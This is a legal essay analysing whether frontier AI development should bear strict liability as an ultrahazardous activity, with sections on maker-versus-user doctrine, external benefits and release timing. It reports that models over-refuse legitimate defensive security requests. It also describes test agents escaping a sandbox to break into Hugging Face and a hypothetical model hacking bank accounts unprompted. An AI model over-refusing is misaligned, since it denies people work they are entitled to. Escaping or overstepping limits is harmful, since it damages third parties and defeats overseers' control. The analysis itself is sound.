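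The judges allowed that a claim about *using* the gun might arguably fit the doctrine. But the manufacturers had not used it, and nobody contended that making and marketing guns was dangerous apart from what people later did with them. Holding the makers strictly liable would have amounted to enterprise liability, the theory that a business should bear any loss its products cause. Oregon had already refused to accept that theory as a sufficient reason for strict liability. A comment in the third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, similarly attributes the danger of guns to "their improper use" and not to their sale.

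*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) applied similar reasoning to an accident. Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. A week later, at a yard just outside Chicago, workers saw fluid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid, and about 4,000 gallons escaped. The authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours and ordered the small railway that ran the yard to decontaminate the site, which cost it $981,022.75. The railway sued Cyanamid, and the trial judge held the manufacturer strictly liable.

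The federal appeals court reversed. Judge Richard Posner wrote that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". A manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous after leaving the premises, even if the danger is foreseeable. The relevant activity was transport, which the railways carried out. Posner also thought the car leaked because somebody had handled or maintained it carelessly, since acrylonitrile doesn't eat through a well-kept valve. Other judges have adopted the distinction between substances and activities. *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a 2005 ruling in which a federal court in Nebraska relied on it in a dispute over hydrogen sulfide.

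*Burkett*'s reasoning does not apply to an AI agent that attacks a stranger unprompted, because nobody misused the agent. But nobody misused the acrylonitrile either. It leaked while other companies had charge of it, and that was enough to protect its maker. So the absence of a criminal does not settle whether the developer should be strictly liable. It matters more who was running the agent and how much control the developer still had over it.

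The developer of an open-weight model has no control over it after release. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor nor correct what happens. The developer is at least as remote from the model's use as Cyanamid was from the Chicago yard. A developer that offers its model only through its own service keeps possession of the model and can monitor what customers do, retrain the model and cut off access. Posner distinguished a line of cases that imposed strict liability for storing dangerous chemicals, reasoning that a storer has more control than a shipper. In that respect, a company hosting an agent is more like the storer.

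Posner came close to discussing such a mixed role. Cyanamid had leased and loaded the tank car and had apparently arranged its maintenance, so it might have counted as more than a passive shipper. The railway's lawyer had not argued this, and Posner doubted it would have changed the result, because an active shipper also has a duty to take care and can be sued for negligence. With a hosted agent, the customer chooses the task while the developer supplies and runs the model. Porcaro would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect full damages from either.

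Neither case protects a developer during internal deployment, because the developer has sold nothing. The gun makers won partly because nobody claimed that their own activity was dangerous before a buyer got involved. In a suit over an escaped test agent, the plaintiff's main claim would be that the developer's own activity was dangerous before any sale. The developer would still have Posner's other argument, that better care would have prevented the accident, which is a strong one given the evidence from Hugging Face.

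The distinction between makers and users does cover one accident inside the company, the theft of a model. Ramakrishnan cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court said that merely possessing a legal but dangerous instrument does not make someone automatically liable when another person takes it and uses it illegally. A developer whose model was stolen by hackers would rely on that ruling, even if it had never sold or published anything.

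Posner also left a small opening for claims about released models. He wrote that if Cyanamid could feasibly have made a less hazardous chemical that served the same purpose, there would have been an argument for holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents in shipment. He did not decide how strong that argument would be, because the railway had not proposed a substitute. Developers make similar choices when they decide which tasks to train a model on and which skills to leave out, and a customer who buys access to the finished model cannot change those decisions. A plaintiff who could point to a safer way of training an equally useful model could therefore make this argument for strict liability.

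But the current distinction between makers and users gives developers an awkward incentive. A company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can watch for problems, is more exposed to strict liability than one that publishes the weights and gives up all control.

### An activity without a location

Posner explained the point of the location factor in the 1977 list with *Guille v. Swan*, a case from 1822. A balloonist came down in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that rushed to rescue him trampled it. He had to pay for the damage, although he had not been careless. Nobody at the time could land a balloon at a chosen spot, but he could have flown in the thinly populated country outside the city. When more care would not help, strict liability gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

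The parties in the acrylonitrile case also disputed location. The trial judge had treated the homes beside the freight yard as a reason for strict liability, according to the summary in ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co*. Posner replied that railway hubs are in cities, so sending hazardous chemicals around all of them would be prohibitively expensive, and that longer routes over worse track might cause more accidents. Strict liability is less useful where an activity cannot realistically be moved.

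Software looks like an extreme example of this. A company can copy a model to any data centre, and an agent with an internet connection can reach a hospital on another continent as easily as the office next door. Moving OpenAI's servers to a desert would not have protected Hugging Face. The Oregon Supreme Court also quoted Judge John Minor Wisdom, who read the 1977 Restatement as concerned with direct harm to people "in the vicinity", and a program has nobody in its vicinity in the ordinary sense.

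The objection about location is the weakest of these objections. Section 20 leaves location out, and the older list includes it as only one of six factors. Being able to hurt people at any distance also doesn't make an activity safer.

The danger of software also depends on its network connections, much as the danger of explosives depends on how close they are to houses. A developer can test hacking agents on machines with or without internet access, and strict liability would give the developer a reason to choose the isolated machines. That incentive might even be too strong, since the UK AI Security Institute could not have learned what its agents would do to outsiders by testing them on an isolated machine.

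A plaintiff could go further and argue that an escape from a sandbox repeats *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In both cases, something the defendants kept for their own purposes got out through a flaw they did not know about, and the victim had no part in the activity. Blackburn's phrase about things "likely to do mischief if it escapes" fits the agents well. The comparison also helps with the distinction between maker and user, because Posner treated *Rylands* as a storage case in which the defendant was the right one, the person carrying on the activity.

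The comparison is weaker in other respects. Water flooded Fletcher's mine, whereas the agents copied files, which raises the problem of physical harm again. The mill's owners also had no warning, while OpenAI had several. And American courts now attach less importance to escape than the comparison suggests. LexPlug's *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas Company* summarises a 1970 Oregon case about a man who was helping to insulate a gas tank on the defendant's site. The court held that storing large amounts of gas in a populated area was abnormally dangerous, and that strict liability extended to harm on the premises. If strict liability does not require the gas to escape, then escape cannot be what makes an activity ultrahazardous, and the plaintiff still has to show a danger that care would not have removed.

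The comparison with *Rylands* therefore answers the objection about place well enough. It adds little to the rest of the plaintiff's case.

### Frontier models and ordinary software

Reasonable care cannot remove every bug from a large program, yet courts have not called programming ultrahazardous. In fact, software companies have faced unusually little risk of tort liability. *How Should AI Liability Work* describes an implicit "liability wall" around them, which exists because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world and because it is hard to prove that something intangible caused such harm. The essay adds that this was already changing before powerful AI reached the market.

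A judge would want to know how far a ruling against a frontier developer would extend. In the acrylonitrile case, the railway's lawyer had no good answer to a similar question. Acrylonitrile ranked fifty-third on a list of 125 hazardous materials shipped in large volumes by rail, and she acknowledged that her reasoning would make shippers strictly liable for the 52 materials ranked above it and quite possibly the 72 below. Posner noted that no court had recognised such broad liability.

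A plaintiff suing over harm from AI can argue that software with unavoidable bugs is not necessarily dangerous. A mistake in a spreadsheet program may be impossible to rule out, but it rarely creates a highly significant risk of physical harm. Programs that control aircraft or medical equipment can kill, so she would have to argue that careful testing reduces their risk to an acceptable level. These arguments exclude most software from the ultrahazardous category without mentioning AI.

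In Noema, Weil drew a more specific line, describing the activity as training and deploying advanced systems "with poorly understood capabilities and goals". Programmers write a payroll system's instructions and can usually find the faulty one when it goes wrong, whereas a frontier model's behaviour comes out of training rather than being written instruction by instruction. The line also has to depend on what the system can do, because opacity alone would cover harmless systems, such as a small neural network that sorts photographs of cats.

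Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw this line clearly. Designing new pathogens would be an abnormally dangerous capability, and sending emails very efficiently would not. He places between them a model that can carry out a long cyberattack by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. He sees no deep conceptual difference between these abilities, only differences in how much serious harm to expect. He argues that a court weighing expected harm might as well do so openly, under negligence.

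This is a fair description of the problem, but the same problem arises in much of the existing doctrine. A large store of petrol differs from a small one only in quantity. Oregon's judges had to draw a line of degree in *Koos v. Roth* (1982), which the *Burkett* opinion discusses. They held field burning abnormally dangerous because it created an "effectively uncontrollable" danger of serious harm, whereas people can readily avoid the ordinary risks of common uses of fire with due care. The ruling did not make lighting a stove ultrahazardous. A court could distinguish a frontier agent from a payroll program in the same way.

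Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger as a complaint about predictability. A farmer knows in advance that he is going to burn a field, but a developer may not know what its model can do until after release, because a little further training, or better tools around the model, can sharply raise its abilities. The developer could learn from a court judgment years later that its activity had been ultrahazardous. This is less of a problem in a suit over a test of how well a model can hack, because the developer chose the test for that purpose.

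### Why "product" is a different question

Lawyers also argue about whether software is a "product", but that is a separate dispute. Products liability makes a seller pay for harm caused by a defect in what it sold, whereas liability for an ultrahazardous activity doesn't require a defect. Burkett lost on both theories, because the gun worked as intended and because selling it was not the kind of activity that counts as ultrahazardous.

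American law is unsettled on whether software is a product. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), as Ramakrishnan reports, a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product. The Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) said the same of a chatbot. In 2023, a California trial court had ruled that social media platforms are not products, though it allowed negligence claims against them. Even where software counts as a product, much of product liability law is less strict than its reputation. Ramakrishnan points out that one common test for a defective design, which compares the product's risks with its usefulness, is close to negligence.

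Products liability also depends on a sale or some other distribution. An article in Lawfare describes it as applying once a product has entered the marketplace and harmed an end user, typically through injury or property damage. It is therefore most useful for released models, where the distinction between makers and users makes the ultrahazardous label hardest to apply. It does not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test, which is the case that best fits the label.

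The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it. The directive also does not create a class of ultrahazardous activities.

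### What binds a court and what a legislature can change

The rules about physical harm and economic loss bind courts most firmly. A trial judge cannot ignore them, although a state's highest court can change its own precedents, as New York's did for blasting. The distinction between makers and users is nearly as firm for released models, but it gives a court no reason to reject a claim about internal testing. Location counts only in states that still use the six factors, and even there a judge can find that other factors outweigh it. A judge can decide one case without a complete theory of which software is dangerous, but she has good reason to be cautious without one.

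A legislature can remove the first three obstacles by making stolen data or lost income recoverable, making developers liable, and leaving location out of the test. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, wants strict liability for those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems, which would override *Burkett* for the models it covered. Abolishing the economic-loss rule entirely would revive Cardozo's concern about unlimited claims, so a careful drafter would probably limit which financial losses count.

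Distinguishing frontier models from other software is harder to solve by statute. A statute can replace a judge's estimate of danger with a measurable threshold, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers know in advance whether they are covered. But such a measure only approximates danger. A smaller model trained later may have the same dangerous capabilities as an earlier one above the threshold, so the legislature would have to keep revising the number.

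## The objection that general-purpose systems do too many things

Even a rule that perfectly separated frontier models from other software would cover a great deal of harmless activity. A model that can break into a server can usually also tutor students, draft contracts and help doctors with a diagnosis. Ramakrishnan bases his main argument against strict liability on this fact. If a developer must pay for all the harm its model does, while other people enjoy much of the benefit for free, the developer will hold back products that would leave society better off.

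### Countless uses and unpaid benefits

The argument is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot work out most of the ways it might hurt people, as the developer of a model that only steers cars can, because customers keep finding new uses for it and new ways to modify it. Risks that nobody can list are hard to insure. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a maker of component parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the maker of a sound part liable for harm from a defective finished product. The court doubted that such a company could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product that others might combine with its own.

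The next part of the argument concerns external benefits, meaning gains to other people that the producer is not paid for. General-purpose technologies such as computers and the internet produce many of them, and Ramakrishnan expects AI models to do the same. If a model helps a hospital's researchers find a treatment, the developer may earn a few subscription fees, while most of the gain goes to patients it never deals with. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm its model causes but does not compensate it for the benefit to those patients.

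Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with several imaginary cases. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a novice can hack into a crypto wallet and empty it. In another, a university obtains a copy of a model and carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. In a third, a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, and the patient dies. A fully general strict liability rule would make the original developer pay in every case. He thinks virtually all courts would reject such a rule, since even negligence law doesn't require a car dealer to check that buyers have driving licences.

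These cases count against strict liability for everything a model does, but the ultrahazardous label would impose it only for the kinds of harm that justify the label. Nobody proposes the label because chatbots misdiagnose people, so both patients would have to prove negligence, as would the pedestrian hit by the dynamite lorry.

The coding tutor is a harder case. If a legislature labeled advanced AI development ultrahazardous because models can help people break into computers, a break-in by the tutor's pupil seems like the kind of harm it had in mind, even though teaching programming is among the most ordinary services a model can provide.

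The point about foresight is also a somewhat weaker argument against the ultrahazardous label. A developer can't anticipate every misuse, but the gravest ones are well known, and Ramakrishnan himself notes that developers have publicly pledged to reduce them. Insurers might still refuse to cover a catastrophic cyberattack, but they would refuse because of its size, not because it was unforeseen.

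### When strict liability stops a worthwhile release

Strict liability can be too harsh when an activity also benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $3 billion after all costs except liability, benefit other people by $2 billion, and cause $4 billion of expected harm that reasonable care can't prevent. Society would gain 3 + 2 − 4 = $1 billion. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for all the harm, so it would expect to lose $1 billion and would withhold the model. A developer liable only for negligence wouldn't have to pay if it had taken reasonable care, so it would expect to keep the $3 billion and would release the model.

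Changing the expected harm changes which rule gives the right result:

| Expected harm | Net gain to society | Developer under strict liability | Careful developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $3 billion | Releases (gains $1 billion) | Releases (gains $3 billion) |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | Withholds (would lose $1 billion) | Releases (gains $3 billion) |
| $6 billion | −$1 billion | Withholds (would lose $3 billion) | Releases (gains $3 billion) |

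Let B be the developer's own gain, E the external benefit and H the expected harm. The release benefits society if B + E is greater than H. A strictly liable developer releases only if B is greater than H, while a careful developer under negligence releases whenever B is positive. Strict liability therefore prevents a beneficial release when H lies between B and B + E, and negligence allows a harmful one when H is greater than B + E.

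Shavell gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of external benefits. The firm's price ought to rise by $4,000, but strict liability raises it by $5,000 and negligence doesn't raise it at all. Shavell concludes that neither rule is ideal by itself, and that larger external benefits favour negligence while larger harms favour strict liability.

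Nobody has reliable figures for frontier AI, and people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe will disagree about which row of the table applies. Someone who thinks a release carries even a small chance of killing millions of people will put the expected harm far above any plausible benefit. Ramakrishnan's objection gives that person no reason to spare the developer, but it is much more persuasive to someone who expects only ordinary fraud and hacking.

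The size of the external benefit is also disputed. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties. But whatever a customer gains beyond the price she pays is still external to the developer, which can recover some of it by charging more. If the developer could collect just over $1 billion of the $2 billion this way, the release in the example would become profitable even under strict liability.

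A developer is unlikely to collect all of the value its system creates. Shavell illustrates the difficulty with the example of a railway that extends its service to a town. The railway doesn't know how much each resident values the trains, so it can't charge each of them that amount. A price also can't recover the gains of people who are not customers. Open-weight release is the extreme case, because anyone can use the model without paying its developer. Ramakrishnan lists independent safety research, privacy and a less concentrated market among the possible benefits of such a release.

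The example also treats the expected harm as fixed. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that if developers can make their systems much safer without giving up much of the benefit, liability will mostly push them to do so. Suppose the developer could halve the $4 billion of expected harm by spending $500 million on safeguards. Under strict liability, it would expect to gain $500 million from the release, so it would pay for the safeguards and release the system. Society would gain $2.5 billion instead of $1 billion.

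The third Restatement dropped value to the community as a factor, so a judge who follows it has less room to consider external benefits. However, *The Domain of Torts*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, argues that tort liability in practice depends on whether the defendant was seeking a private or a public benefit. If so, benefits can affect a case even when they are not a formal factor.

### Stopping the activity or subsidising it

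The bluntest answer to Ramakrishnan is that an activity should stop if its earnings can't cover the damage it causes. In *Powell v Fall*, an English case from 1880, sparks from a steam traction engine on the highway set fire to a haystack, and the engine's owner had to pay. Lord Justice Bramwell reasoned that if the owner's reward won't cover the damage, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

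Bramwell's test gives the wrong answer in the $4 billion example because it compares the owner's reward with the damage and leaves out what other people gain. But he also argued, on grounds of fairness, that the loss should fall on neither the community nor the injured person, and it is hard to see why the owner of a haystack should finance benefits for everyone else. Ramakrishnan replies that suppressing a valuable activity harms people too, and that courts may refuse some victims compensation to avoid this. This answers the charge of inefficiency better than the charge of unfairness, because the victim had a right to his haystack and the people who would miss out on the benefit had no right to it.

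Ramakrishnan also gives a real example, vaccines. He thinks liability has probably driven some off the market or reduced their production, and he cites research that attributes the industry's revival to legislation shielding manufacturers. Vaccines suit his argument because they also protect people who don't take them, but they are weaker evidence about AI models, whose benefits to non-users are less certain.

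Combining strict liability with a subsidy could preserve the benefit and still compensate the victim. Shavell would make the blasting firm pay for all $5,000 of harm and give it $1,000 for the benefit to others. In the AI example, a $2 billion subsidy leaves the strictly liable developer with $3 billion + $2 billion − $4 billion = $1 billion, so it releases the model. If the expected harm were $6 billion, the developer would still lose $1 billion by releasing the model and would rightly hold it back. With the subsidy, the developer makes the right choice in every row of the table.

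Weil makes the same proposal for AI, suggesting grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of development that benefit others. He points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. In his view, letting developers pass the cost of accidents on to other people amounts to a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy", because a developer gains from it whether or not its work benefits anyone else.

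Setting the right subsidy would require estimating the external benefits in advance. Ramakrishnan doubts that this is practical even for cars, and thinks it is much less practical for models with unpredictable uses. Reimbursing developers after they lose a lawsuit might be easier, but he objects that this would in effect be a government compensation scheme for injuries caused by AI. If the government is going to pay anyway, there is no need to make victims sue a developer first.

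### Why a subsidised model might still refuse to help

Ramakrishnan's better objection to subsidies is that developers decide both whether to release a model and how it responds to millions of different requests. A general subsidy has no effect on most of those decisions.

Suppose a user asks for code that both security staff and criminals could use. Answering earns the developer one cent, brings other people ten cents of expected benefit and causes five cents of expected harm. Society gains six cents if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer loses four, so it will train the model to refuse. A grant of $2 billion doesn't change this, since the developer receives it either way. Only a subsidy tied to this kind of answer would help. Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to enact such a detailed subsidy, which would also take great expertise to run.

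He sees the same problem with questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, the developer may make the model far too cautious. Strict liability could also lead a developer to prefer business customers to the general public, who are more likely to use a chatbot during a mental-health crisis. Neither example counts for much against the ultrahazardous label, which would hardly cover these injuries. The request for code does count against it, because supporters want the label partly because AI could help people carry out cyberattacks.

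Models already refuse a lot of legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) examined 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Frontier models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware. Telling the model that the user had permission to do the task made refusals more common.

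The study doesn't measure the effect of strict liability, since the developers weren't subject to it. But it suggests that current refusal methods respond more to alarming vocabulary than to the user's purpose. If developers tried to prevent more harm with the same methods, they would probably also block more useful work. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the threat of negligence suits can have some of this effect too, because careful developers still face legal costs and mistaken verdicts.

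Developers have options other than refusing everyone, however. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a programme that lets users verify their identity to use its models for high-risk security work. Anthropic later released a powerful model with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable one. Strict liability would give developers more reason to find out who is asking, since serving a hospital's security team is much less risky than serving an anonymous stranger. Some legitimate users would still go without help, especially students and volunteers who can't show that they work for a reputable organisation.

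### Labelling only the dangerous capabilities

A narrower rule would make developers strictly liable only for harm caused by a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens or running cyberattacks without human help. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law would still have to cover the vast range of more ordinary injuries. This is a weak criticism of the rule, because supporters of the ultrahazardous label want it for rare and grave dangers.

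The narrower rule looks most attractive for pathogens. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a model to design a pathogen, and many of these people work at institutions the developer can check. A single misuse could also kill a great many people. If strict liability led developers to restrict this capability to approved laboratories, some useful research might suffer, but ordinary users would barely notice.

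Hacking is more difficult because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Along Ramakrishnan's series of hacking abilities, the external benefits change as well as the danger:

- Carrying out a full attack without human help has few legitimate uses, mostly for specialists who test systems with the owner's permission.
- Finding flaws in sophisticated code is often the first step in an attack, but a company also has to find the flaws in its own code before it can repair them.
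- Finding flaws in simple code is useful to students and small firms, and gives a skilled attacker little that he didn't already have.

A legislature could reasonably apply the ultrahazardous label to full autonomous attacks but not to simple code. Sophisticated code is the difficult case because both the expected harm and the external benefits could be large. Someone would have to compare them, and Ramakrishnan would leave that task to negligence law.

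Courts would also have trouble deciding which capability caused the harm. Suppose a model can run a complete cyberattack, but a criminal uses it only to find a flaw in a hospital's software and then carries out the attack himself. If a judge held that the harm did not result from the labelled capability, courts would need to know which parts of each attack the model performed, and the developer of an open-weight model would have no record of this. If she instead held the developer strictly liable because the model *could* have done the rest, the narrower rule would cover almost any help with computer security from a powerful model.

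A model that developers publish mainly to help defenders is the hardest case for the narrower rule. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2024 statement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that the security community generally thinks open-source security tools help defenders more than they help adversaries, who will often obtain such tools anyway. Suppose that publishing a model makes ten attacks possible and prevents thirty similar ones. A strictly liable developer would pay for the ten attacks and receive nothing for preventing the thirty, so it might not publish the model even though publishing it would reduce the total number of attacks.

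The agency based its statement on experience with conventional security tools, but a model that can carry out an entire attack by itself may favour attackers more. Ramakrishnan calls the effect of AI on the balance between attack and defence "very much an open empirical question". If publishing the model instead made thirty attacks possible and prevented ten, strict liability would discourage a release that society should want to prevent.

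Developers can also give defenders access first, rather than choosing only between full release and none. Anthropic did this with a powerful model in 2026, offering it to operators of critical infrastructure and certain other organisations before releasing it more widely. Strict liability would encourage this, because the developer is less likely to have to pay for flaws that defenders have already repaired. Once several equally capable models are available, a victim may struggle to prove that one more release made any difference, so liability would fall mainly on whoever releases a dangerous capability first.

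### Harm that serves no user

In most of Ramakrishnan's examples, somebody asked the model for help and received something useful. He accepts that the argument changes when a model clearly malfunctions. He contrasts a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide with one that answers a lawyer's hypothetical questions for research, and the lawyer then uses the answers to kill himself. A developer can stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide without depriving anyone of anything valuable, but to avoid liability for the lawyer's death, it might have to withhold ordinary information from many people.

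Weil also separates deliberate misuse from misalignment. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes legislation he has worked on in Rhode Island and New York. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided no user or intermediary intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer of the coding tutor would not be strictly liable, because the pupil intended the theft. The developer whose model the university modified probably wouldn't be either, because the university could have anticipated the results of its careless training.

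Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case that such a rule would cover. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Honest users would lose nothing if the developer trained the model not to do this, so preventing the harm doesn't conflict with answering useful requests.

The developer may still have to choose between paying for an occasional break-in and keeping the model off the market. If the $4 billion of expected harm in the earlier example came entirely from unprompted hacking, a strictly liable developer would still withhold a model that was worth releasing. Ramakrishnan thinks a carefully drafted rule of strict liability for malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, because a blatant malfunction is strong evidence that the developer was negligent. But supporters of the ultrahazardous label believe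 serious malfunctions can happen even when the developer has taken reasonable care. If they are right, a malfunction is weaker evidence of negligence, and the objection about external benefits regains some force.

The objection that general-purpose systems do too many things has less force when an agent escapes during internal testing, because the developer has no customers whose many uses it must foresee or whose requests it might needlessly refuse. The developer can also expect to profit from the research that internal deployment speeds up, and it can weigh that profit against the harm it might have to pay for.

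But some internal work benefits outsiders. Developers use models to test and monitor the safety of other models, and some are trying to build automated safety researchers. The test behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, measured a danger that other developers and the public also need to understand. A company facing strict liability might run fewer such tests.

A subsidy is much more practical for safety tests than for individual chatbot answers. A test has a definite purpose and a cost the developer can estimate, so a government could pay for it on condition that the developer publishes the results and keeps the agents isolated. Weil supports prizes, subsidies and direct government investment for safety research. A government can also do some of the testing itself, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute.

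## How the label would affect the pace of development

A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to build them more carefully, and also to build fewer of them or start later. Economists who study tort law distinguish a firm's care level, which is how carefully it does something, from its activity level, which is whether, how much and how soon it does it. If the ultrahazardous label slowed AI development, it would do so mainly by changing the activity level.

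Shavell's work explains why the liability rule affects how often a defendant carries on an activity. Under negligence, a careful defendant pays nothing however often he repeats the activity, but under strict liability he pays for the harm from every repetition, so he has a reason to stop when another would cost him more in expected damages than it earns.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is slightly better. The longer route puts more pedestrians in danger, but few judges would let a jury hold him liable for choosing it. If driving were subject to strict liability, he would take the long route only if the view was worth more to him than the extra danger to other people.

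A company's activity level also includes when it trains or releases a model. A company might run every test a court would expect and still go ahead too early, if another year of research would have made the model much safer.

### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and taken every precaution a court would require. Releasing it now would earn $3 billion, with a 2 per cent chance of an accident that causes $200 billion of harm. Studying the model for another year before release would reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent and earnings to $2.2 billion. Assume for now that the developer could pay the whole $200 billion and that nobody else gains from the release.

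The expected harm is $4 billion (2 per cent of $200 billion) if the developer releases the model now and $1 billion (0.5 per cent of $200 billion) if it waits.

| | Earnings | Expected harm | Careful developer under negligence | Developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $3 billion | $4 billion | Gains $3 billion | Loses $1 billion |
| Wait a year | $2.2 billion | $1 billion | Gains $2.2 billion | Gains $1.2 billion |

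Under negligence, a careful developer releases the model now because it would gain $3 billion, compared with $2.2 billion if it waited. Under strict liability, the developer waits because it would gain $1.2 billion, whereas releasing now would lose it $1 billion. Waiting is also better for society, which bears the expected harm under either rule.

If a delay would cost a developer $800 million and prevent $3 billion of expected harm, the developer would weigh both figures under strict liability but only the $800 million under negligence.

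Waiting helps only because the developer learns something during the year. If the chance of an accident stayed at 2 per cent, a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1.8 billion by waiting, and would do best never to release the model. If three months of work were enough to make it safer, the developer would have no reason to wait twelve. Strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and delay is one way to reduce the amount they expect to pay. Weil wrote in 2024 that liability might sometimes slow developers down while they made sure their systems were safe, which he thought was often desirable. He added that strict liability would encourage them to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence requires only well-established ones.

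Given cases such as *Burkett*, judges would be more likely to apply the label to training and internal deployment than to release, so a legislature would probably have to act before the label had much effect on release dates. The same calculation applies to starting a training run or putting a thousand agents to work inside the company, except that the profit comes from faster research instead of sales.

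### Whether negligence can reach the decision to build

The example assumes that no court would call the early release itself careless. Weil defends this assumption in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026), which Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. In Weil's view, a negligence court looks at the precautions a defendant could have added. It can't hold him liable for choosing a dangerous activity if he carried it out carefully enough. Weil writes that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and in those cases a court can't identify a precaution the defendant should have added.

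Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is mistaken about both the concept and the law. Releasing a model that remains dangerous can be described as too much activity or as a lack of care in releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. He also cites judges willing to say that a defendant should not have gone ahead at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug company's duty of care as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to keeping the drug off the market. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

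These cases support the principle, but they don't show that courts will readily review a release date. Miss Stone, who was hit by a cricket ball on the road outside the ground, lost because the judges thought the risk was too small. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone", which hardly fits a model that millions of people use without trouble.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss claims of this kind before they reach a jury. Judges may doubt their competence to decide them, or defer to social norms or other branches of government. He expects AI developers to get less deference than drivers do. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but he sees no similar norm that lets a company release a potentially dangerous system on the ground that nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm.

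He also found no case in which an AI company answered a suit over a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued over its chatbot. This is fairly weak evidence against Weil, because a dispute about precautions is an ordinary negligence dispute. It doesn't show what a judge would do if the precautions had been adequate and the plaintiff's only complaint was that the company went ahead.

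Plaintiffs already complain about haste. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If a jury accepted this, it could find OpenAI negligent for moving too fast. But a plaintiff would have a harder negligence case against a company that finished its tests, found a danger it couldn't remove and released the model anyway.

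The delay example is more favourable to Ramakrishnan than it first appears. A jury that knew all the figures would see that the developer could have prevented $3 billion of expected harm by giving up $800 million, and could reasonably conclude that a careful company would have waited. The developer may choose to wait even if it thinks such a verdict unlikely. Let q be the chance that, after an accident, a jury would find the early release negligent. The developer expects to gain 3 − 4q billion dollars by releasing now and $2.2 billion by waiting, assuming a jury would accept that waiting was careful enough. It therefore waits whenever q is more than 0.2.

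Weil's remaining argument is a practical one about who estimates the danger and the benefit of waiting. Under negligence, a jury would have to decide, years later and after a disaster, how dangerous the model had looked and how much another year of study would have helped. Under strict liability, the developer makes those estimates itself, with better information and while it can still change its plans. Negligence could produce the same delay, but only if developers expect courts to examine their timing, and no AI case has yet given them much reason to expect that.

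### Racing against rivals

Frontier developers also watch each other. According to Hyperdimensional, advocates of liability hope it will create a "race to the top" for safety and security. The example gives them some support, because if a rival would also lose $1 billion by releasing its model now, it has no reason to hurry, and the first developer can wait too.

But strict liability doesn't remove the financial advantage of releasing first. Suppose the first company to release a model earns $6 billion, while one that waits a year earns only $1.5 billion because its rival has taken most of the customers. The expected harm is the same as before, $4 billion from releasing now and $1 billion from releasing in a year. A strictly liable developer gains 6 − 4 = $2 billion by releasing now and 1.5 − 1 = $0.5 billion by waiting, so it releases now. If there were no rival and the delay cost only $800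 million, the developer would gain 5.2 − 1 = $4.2 billion by waiting, so it would wait.

Much of the reward for releasing first comes from sales a competitor would otherwise have made. Shifting those sales from one company to another doesn't benefit society, but the developer still counts them when choosing a release date.

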